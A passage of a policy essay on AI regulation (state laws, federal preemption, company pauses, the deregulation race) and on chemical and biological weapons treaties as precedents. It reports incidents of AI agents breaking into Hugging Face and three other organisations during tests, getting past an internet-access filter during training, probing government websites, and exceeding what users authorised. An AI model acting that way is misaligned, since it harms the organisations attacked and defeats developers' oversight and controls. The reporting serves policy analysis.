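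In early December 2026, only California's law is fully in force, and nobody can yet say how well the other two work. The three laws could still affect the rest of the country. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that together the laws already amount to a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

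The laws are much weaker than the rules for aircraft or medicines. Illinois does not require a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model. The developer also writes its own framework, so a company that sets lax thresholds could follow them and pass its audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company subject to the heaviest duties, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue.

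Illinois's law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Under Illinois's definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack even if the law had been in force.

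### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption, but so far it has not done so for AI. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that supporters had twice failed to attach a preemption provision to unrelated bills. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1.

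Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override state AI laws that conflict with them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out on 29 November that none of these measures was a statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president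 nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

States may still retreat under pressure. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

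The most serious attempt in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Their draft bill of June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the act would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

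Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, which changed that bill's prospects. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, possibly without Obernolte's support. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) covered a debate on the subject at the start of December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. All three state laws therefore stand for now.

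This dispute is mostly about who should regulate AI developers, and people on both sides assume that somebody can. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft, which would have restrained the states, would also have required federal audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those terms are stricter than Illinois's rules. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, told the panel Keith covered that he wanted a single harmonised national approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", using the speed of AI as an argument for letting states regulate it.

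### Companies can slow down

Companies can change the speed of AI, which the pacing argument takes as given, because they choose when to train and release their models. In 2026, two of the leading developers slowed down.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning after the attack on Hugging Face. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The two-week pause covered models that OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

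In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall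 Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

Some people in the industry wanted a more general slowdown. More than 1,100 AI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he mentioned Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

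These pauses show that a leading company can stop a training run or cancel a release without collapsing, so it could comply with a law requiring it to do so. They are much weaker evidence that companies will stop when doing so would really hurt them. OpenAI and Anthropic acted after embarrassing incidents, the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

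AI companies can also easily withdraw their promises. Anthropic's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped the pledge in February, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what we would expect if the sceptics are right about rivalry, and Anthropic presents itself as an unusually careful company.

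The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A bill in the House, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make slowing down a legal duty. According to National Law Review, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm.

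### Whether deregulation buys a lead

The sceptics' case depends heavily on rivalry. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) challenges this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Giving up oversight would make sense only if extra speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first made the country safer overall. Abiri argues that all three assumptions are wrong.

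The evidence on whether a lead in AI lasts comes mainly from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and its AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper training, published models and researchers who change jobs.

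These figures are good evidence that money and chips did not produce a large, lasting lead in those years. But some of the convergence may come from the tests, because the gap between the best models on both sides has to shrink as they approach full marks, even if one is still much better at harder work. More recent scores suggest a gap remains. On an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model, which it placed ahead of other Chinese open models. A rival can stay only a few months behind and still have a noticeably weaker model at any given time.

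A lead of a few months may also matter more in future than it did in 2024. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a small lead could grow instead of disappearing. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but it cannot be ruled out using data from 2024. Those data also don't show how the United States would have done under stricter rules, because it had few binding rules for AI developers at the time.

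Abiri's evidence also partly counts against regulation. If rivals catch up within months, the argument about rivalry is weaker, but the argument about spread is stronger, because a rule on one country's developers loses its effect sooner. Abiri notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model using weaker chips designed to satisfy American export limits. This makes it harder to argue for regulating AI through its chip suppliers.

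Abiri relies on other industries for evidence about the burden of rules. After American drug law changed in 1992, the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under the regulator's supervision raised about 15% more money. These examples show that a well-funded regulator with clear deadlines can work quickly, but not that regulation causes no delay, and even ten months is a long time in AI. One survey that Abiri cites as evidence about AI rules actually asked investors about digital assets, the category that includes cryptocurrencies.

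Abiri acknowledges counterexamples. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most. Chinese regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. That is longer than the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models. But the delay undermines the claim that China lets its developers do as they like, which is the usual argument against regulating AI in America. Most later Chinese models passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork the regulators wanted.

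Abiri shows that the benefits of deregulation are smaller and less certain than its supporters claim. But the evidence does not show that safety rules have no drawbacks, and a government that imposed long delays on its own developers could well fall behind.

### Separate rules for separate harms

The narrow case starts from a more pessimistic view. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, doubts that a treaty could or should regulate something as widespread as AI. It recommends separate agreements on separate problems and names armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, as a suitable place to start.

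The essay draws on a theory of rational institutional design, which holds that states shape agreements to fit the problems they need to solve. Some are coordination problems, such as setting a shared technical standard, in which everybody gains from following the same rule and nobody gains much from breaking it. Others are cooperation problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma, which need a way to catch or deter cheats. A single treaty on AI would have to deal with both kinds, whereas a treaty on one problem could include only the provisions it needs and would leave governments less to bargain over.

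The record of broad agreements so far supports this view. Abiri notes that the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments promised to work together on the risks of frontier AI, was to meet again. The G7's reporting scheme for advanced models is voluntary. The United States has rejected strict international caps on frontier models, and China has warned against any framework that might contain its progress.

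Within countries, the narrow case has a practical advantage over the broad one because it regulates people the law can already reach. A rule against discrimination in hiring binds an employer whether it rents a frontier model or runs an old one it downloaded. This answers much of the sceptics' argument about copies that nobody can recall. Such rules also have unusually wide political support. The Trump administration's March 2026 proposal would still let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Fiefia would likewise leave online safety for children, deepfakes and fraud to the states, but wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

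The narrow case is weakest on those catastrophic risks. A rule about use works mainly through the threat of punishment, which will not deter someone who is willing to die in an attack. Such a rule may also apply too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and evaded an internet filter during training, before any customer had used the models involved. No law on hiring, fraud or deepfakes would have covered either event, whereas Illinois's law at least requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. Negotiating a separate agreement for each harm also takes time, and a new harm may not fit any of them.

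The weapons treaties combine the two approaches. They prohibit work with a hostile purpose and leave civilian chemistry and biology legal, in line with the narrow case. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires companies with no hostile purpose to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors.

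## How chemical weapons are controlled and how well it has worked

States took most of a century to agree to those declarations and inspections. They first tried to ban poison gas in 1899, before any army had used it on a large scale. At a peace conference in The Hague, governments including Germany, France and Russia promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Mahan, refused to sign. One of his objections was that nobody had yet developed such a shell, so nobody could know whether it would be crueller than existing weapons.

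On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the opposing trenches. Germany could claim that it had kept to the wording of the 1899 Hague Declaration, which banned gas projectiles but did not mention cylinders. But both sides soon fired gas shells as well, which the declaration plainly forbade, so a better-drafted ban would probably have failed too. By the end of the First World War, the armies had used more than 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million.

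The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is broader. It bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids, materials or devices, however they are delivered. But it let states keep developing, making and storing the weapons, and it provided for no inspectors. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, which reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke even that promise when it used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Armies used little gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, though the main powers held large stocks.

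A ban on possession took much longer. Negotiators worked on it in Geneva from 1972 to 1992, according to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 78 years after Ypres. The treaty that people cite as a precedent for AI therefore arrived several generations after the harm it deals with.

### Iraq and the export controls that followed

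Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 and broke it on a large scale in the 1980s. During its war with Iran, it used mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and nerve agents, which stop the body from controlling its muscles. Experts sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had injured Iranian soldiers. The Security Council condemned the attacks and in 1986 named Iraq as responsible, but it imposed no sanctions for them. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people, mostly civilians.

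Iraq had bought much of what it needed for its chemical weapons from ordinary chemical suppliers abroad. One purchase was thiodiglycol, a solvent used in inks and textile dyes that can also be made into mustard gas. A Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, shipped Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of it. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

Australia responded in 1985 by inviting other exporting countries to coordinate their controls. The resulting Australia Group is an informal arrangement without a treaty, and now has 43 members, counting the European Union. Members agree on lists of precursors, equipment and biological materials, and each requires its exporters to get a licence before selling anything on those lists. If one member refuses a licence, the others consult it before approving a similar sale, so a buyer can't simply try another country. Many members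 also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer wants them for weapons.

The group can change its lists faster than states can amend a treaty, because its members decide by consensus at a meeting and parliaments don't have to ratify the change. Each member still has to update its own export rules. But the group covers only its members' exports, and China, one of the world's largest chemical producers, is not a member. Some developing countries have long complained that the group is a club of rich suppliers that restricts trade the Convention promises to keep open. Companies have also evaded the controls, and in 2019 a Belgian court convicted three firms of shipping restricted chemicals to Syria without licences. Export controls make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and they allow prosecutors to charge suppliers who break the rules,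 but they don't stop a state that can make its own precursors.

### What the Convention forbids

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, requires each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Parties give up the right to retaliate in kind, which had weakened the Geneva Protocol. They must also destroy their existing chemical weapons and the factories that made them.

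The treaty's most important drafting choice is its definition of a chemical weapon. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its holder means it for a purpose that the treaty permits and keeps a type and amount that suit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical, however it is made, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

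A waterworks, for example, may keep enough chlorine to disinfect a city's drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an air force puts it in a barrel to drop on a town. A laboratory may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks. A government that stored hundreds of tonnes and said they were for testing masks would fail the test of amount, even if nobody could prove what it intended. Because the ban does not depend on a list, it also covers poisons the drafters did not foresee.

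Inspectors do need lists, since they cannot visit every place that holds something toxic. The Convention therefore has three schedules of chemicals. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention, the drafters chose the chemicals by their toxicity, their history of use in war and their commercial usefulness. The treaty also covers large plants that make organic chemicals on none of the lists, because many of them could switch to making something worse. The main thresholds, in amounts per year, are these:

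| List | Typical contents | A plant must declare above | Inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | 100 grams | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above ten times the declaration level |
| Schedule 3 | Bulk industrial chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
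| No schedule | Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | Above 200 tonnes |

No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for all permitted purposes combined. The schedules only determine who has to make declarations and admit inspectors. An unlisted poison intended for war is just as illegal as sarin, but a company doesn't have to declare it unless its plant is large enough to fall under the last row of the table.

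### One chemical through the system

Suppose an ink factory in India legally uses 15 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, the solvent that Iraq bought in bulk. India applies the Convention to such companies through a national law. The bill's statement of purpose on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, proposed requiring companies in relevant activities to register with the government. It also proposed a National Authority to collect their data, check that their declarations were accurate and coordinate OPCW inspections.

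The factory reports to the National Authority, which reports to the OPCW and is involved in all of the OPCW's dealings with the factory. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains that a new party must send its first declaration within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for it. It must then declare every year. Because the factory uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol, India has to declare the factory's name, location and owner, how much of the chemical it made, processed or consumed in the past year, what it used it for, and what it expects to do in the coming year. India also reports its total imports and exports of thiodiglycol. The OPCW can compare these totals with figures from India's trading partners, so a missing shipment may show up as a mismatch.

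The factory uses more than ten tonnes, so the OPCW may also inspect it, with at least 48 hours' notice. The inspection lasts at most four days unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors compare the factory's production, stock and sales records with its declaration, look at the areas where workers store and handle the chemical, and may take samples. They check that the declaration is right, that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to another purpose, and that the site contains no Schedule 1 chemicals. The factory can protect trade secrets unrelated to these checks. It may export its surplus only to buyers in countries that have joined the Convention.

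This is a fairly light burden for legitimate companies, which helps to explain why the chemical industry supported the treaty. It also limits what inspectors can find. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from its usual 241. Several thousand plants are subject to inspection, so most go years between visits. Small users never appear in the system. The thresholds suit a treaty aimed at governments making weapons by the tonne, but they are much less useful against a small group that needs only a few kilograms.

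### When one country suspects another

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so the Convention has a separate procedure for suspected secret ones. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another party's territory. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* page describes this as a commitment to inspections "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. The accused state can still cover equipment and restrict access to sensitive rooms, but must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in other ways.

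A challenge inspection is hard to block. Three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 member states, must vote against an inspection to stop it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. Most arms control treaties would need the accused state's agreement to an inspection.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that, by mid-2025, no party had requested a challenge inspection or the Convention's formal investigation of alleged use since the Convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear that they would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, that the accused country would demand an inspection in return, or that publishing their grounds for suspicion would expose their spies. The OPCW has instead sent improvised missions to Syria and other countries, including Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia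 and Ukraine, usually at the host's invitation.

The same update suggests that many members have not prepared for a surprise inspection. Only 144 of the 193 gave inspectors two-year visas, had promised to, or did not require visas. The treaty also requires members to name the airport or border crossing where a team would arrive, but 51 had not. The OPCW still trains inspectors for such missions every year. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but no one can measure how much.

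Decisions about a violation go to the Executive Council and then to the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members. Each state has one vote in the Conference, which first tries to reach a consensus. If it can't reach one, the chair defers the matter for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide, as the OPCW explains. No state has a veto, whereas Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have one in the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

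OPCW members have become more willing to vote instead of deciding by consensus. The *OPCW* page on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, records that the Conference's 26th session passed a budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. China dislikes this trend, and Xinhua's *China calls for multilateralism in ban on chemical weapons* (2025) quotes its complaint that "politicization and division" challenge the tradition of consensus. But if every decision had required consensus, any member could have blocked action against Syria.

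### The declared stockpiles

The strongest evidence that the Convention works is the destruction of the weapons that members declared. The United States destroyed the last of them at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) reported that 72,304.34 tonnes had been destroyed since 1997, all under its verification. A Pentagon official quoted by Israel National News said this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Convention.

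Destroying the stockpiles took far longer than the treaty allowed. Members had until 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017, and the United States, with about 28,000, finished in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. American communities near the depots objected to incinerators, and Congress made the army develop other methods for two sites. In 1985 the army had expected to pay $1.7 billion and finish by 1994. Estimates of the eventual cost are around $40 billion, or well over a million dollars per tonne.

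The treaty survived the missed deadline because both countries kept destroying weapons in front of inspectors and the other members preferred a late result to a confrontation. A treaty can apparently survive a long delay if everyone can see that the late party is still complying. But in 1985, years before the Convention existed, Congress had already ordered the US Army to destroy most of its old stock. The treaty was responsible for the verification and for binding everyone else, but some of those 72,304 tonnes would have been destroyed without it.

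The total also covers only what governments admitted to having. SpaceWar noted at the time that some states were believed to keep secret reserves. Work also continues to destroy old weapons that Japan left in China after the Second World War, according to *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, from Britain's Ministry of Defence.

### A sect makes sarin

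Two years before the Convention came into force, a Japanese sect showed that private groups as well as governments could carry out chemical attacks. On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, which expected the end of the world, released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people, and more than 5,000 sought treatment. The sect had also released sarin in the city of Matsumoto the previous June, killing eight people.

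Aum had trained chemists, its own factory building and tens of millions of dollars. It bought chemicals through companies it controlled in Japan, so it needed no export licence. Japan had signed the Convention but had not yet ratified it. Even if the treaty had been in force, the sect would not have declared its factory, so OPCW inspectors would have had no reason to visit. Japanese police were better placed to act. They had found traces linked to sarin near Aum's compound months before the subway attack, but did not raid the compound until two days after the attack.

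Against such groups, the Convention relies mostly on the criminal laws that its members must pass and on their duty to keep track of the listed chemicals. The OPCW (2026) has restated its position that full implementation of the Convention "is in itself a contribution to global anti-terrorist efforts". This is reasonable, but it leaves the job to national police forces, some of which are much better than others. The Islamic State group later made mustard gas in parts of Iraq and Syria that no government controlled. In 2024, OPCW investigators found that it had used the gas against the Syrian town of Marea in 2015.

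The Aum attack is also evidence that a chemical attack was difficult for a small group in 1995. The sect had money and staff, but it produced impure sarin and spread it crudely. A better attack could have killed far more people. Very few groups have tried anything similar since. It is unclear how much this is due to the Convention, to the difficulty of the chemistry, or to terrorists' preference for bombs.

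### Syria after it joined

The Convention's worst failure is Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after joining. On 21 August 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government fired sarin-filled rockets at Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), a report in Arabic, puts the dead at more than 1,400, though some other counts are lower. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to disarm Syria. Syria joined the Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

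In 2014, during Syria's civil war, an international operation shipped those chemicals out of the country for destruction. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. But Syria's declaration was false. According to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), the OPCW blamed Assad's government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared stock was gone, so Syria had either hidden some sarin or made more.

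The OPCW's first fact-finding teams could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to assign blame, and it found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's Conference, where Russia had no veto, voted 82 to 24 to give the organization its own team to identify those responsible. That team issued the Ltamenah finding in 2020. It later blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and on Douma, where 43 people died in April 2018. Syria and Russia denied such findings at the time, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

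Syria's punishment was mild. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding, and Syria did nothing. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time it had done this to any member, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria kept its hidden weapons for as long as Assad ruled.

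The full extent of the deception began to emerge only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025), Fernando Arias told members that the change followed "11 years of obstruction". The new government let inspectors in, and they visited three times between March and June 2025. Assad had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), published in May, reported that more than 100 others may have been involved. Inspectors had just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. They had settled only seven of the 26 questions they had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared gas cylinders had disappeared after Syria reported them.

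Syria has started destroying chemical weapons again. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in September 2026 that Syria had declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical for making nerve agents. According to an unofficial transcript of United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), inspectors had watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction since 2014. Syria's emergencies minister told the Conference that the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents by late November, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. OPCW teams had also found what was probably more weapons equipment earlier in November.

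Members rewarded this cooperation before Syria had met the original conditions. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing every measure the Council had demanded. In November 2025 the Conference allowed the Council to act on partial progress instead. The OPCW reported in May 2026 that Syria had completed none of the original measures, but the Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. According to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026), 67 states sponsored the decision and the Council adopted it by consensus.

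The treaty looks better when judged by harm instead of violations. Assad lost 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and no later attack killed as many people as Ghouta, though American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 may also have restrained him. The inspectors also did their job better than the hidden weapons suggest, because they reported for years that Syria's declaration did not add up. They could not force Syria to correct it, and the Convention's penalties did not either. Assad's concealment ended only when he lost the civil war.

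There are current allegations of chemical weapons use outside Syria too. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025) described the growing number of alleged uses worldwide as "of great concern". In October 2026, Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, used its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* to accuse Russia of poisonings with Novichok nerve agents and of using riot control agents in Ukraine. It also raised reports of chemical weapons in Sudan. Russia denies the accusations against it. In 2023 it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, which is embarrassing for a major power but has little practical effect on it.

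### How AI strains the lists

AI could weaken the controls where they depend on lists and visible factories. Software can now help chemists predict a molecule's properties and plan how to make it. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its scientific advisers warned that such tools could make harmful chemicals easier to design. They also thought the organisation could use the tools to anticipate threats that the schedules may not cover. The general purpose criterion would make any weapon designed this way illegal at once, but declarations and routine inspections would mostly miss it, because its ingredients might not be listed and the amounts might be small.

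The advisers were also concerned about automated laboratories, which carry out experiments with little human help, sometimes under remote control. Inspectors and intelligence services look for signs such as unusual purchases, specialised buildings and groups of trained chemists. If a machine in one country can do the work for a customer in another, some of those signs may disappear. These laboratories are still mostly in advanced research centres, though commercial versions are spreading. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an American defence official, went further at a conference in London in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* quotes her as saying that AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones are "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons.

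The Aum sect's main difficulty was a lack of practical skill, so a tool that supplied some of that skill would be a concern. But advice from software does not provide a safe workplace, the right materials or a way to spread a poison, and the advisers did not claim that AI had already helped anybody carry out a chemical attack.

The OPCW's advisers discussed AI at a workshop in 2017 and recommended in 2018 that the organisation keep assessing it. In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on the subject in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. A working group of 15 experts then spent 2025 studying it, and the OPCW released the group's report on 11 March 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The full study came eight years after the first recommendation to watch AI. The group thought that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient"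 at the present pace of change, and asked for continuous monitoring.

Many of its 16 recommendations are about how the OPCW could use AI. The organisation receives declarations in many languages and formats, and the group wants software to convert them into searchable data and flag inconsistencies, with a person checking the results. This could help find mismatches in trade figures that might reveal diverted thiodiglycol. The group also wants the OPCW to hire data scientists, train inspectors in simulated factories, and test whether AI can identify chemicals faster from sensor readings.

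The recommendations on misuse are more modest. They would have the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell chemical-planning software, warn those companies about the risks, and give governments warning signs to look for. None of the 16 recommendations would add a chemical to the schedules, lower a threshold or impose a duty on an AI company, though an advisory group could only propose such changes.

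Members' reactions have been polite but mixed. At the Executive Council in March 2026, the European Union (2026) welcomed the work on AI's risks and opportunities. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations, a much cooler response in diplomatic language, and stressed members' right to cooperate in peaceful chemistry. Tighter controls would need support from countries in both camps. Britain wants members to update verification for new technology, including through the next Review Conference, which is due in 2028 and will examine the whole treaty.

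## How biological weapons are controlled and how well it has worked

States banned biological weapons outright two decades before they banned chemical ones, in a much shorter treaty with only 15 articles and no inspectors. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other living agents to spread disease, or use toxins, which are poisons that living things make. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the treaty as the first among many states to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

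### What the treaty forbids

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. This is an early form of the general purpose criterion, which the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted twenty years later.

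Article I names purposes instead of organisms because few organisms are useful only for war. Doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms, and researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines. A list of organisms would also have gone out of date. Biologists learned to move genes between species at about the time the treaty opened for signature in 1972. Article I still covers engineered microbes as well as natural ones, because it applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production".

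The drawback is that legality can depend on intention. One defence laboratory may grow a pathogen to test a vaccine, while another does nearly the same work to learn how to defeat the vaccine. Only the second laboratory breaks the treaty, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. The treaty sets no deadline, and countries have moved at different speeds. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before the treaty took effect. The United States ratified the treaty in 1975 but did not make private possession of biological weapons a specific federal crime until 1990.

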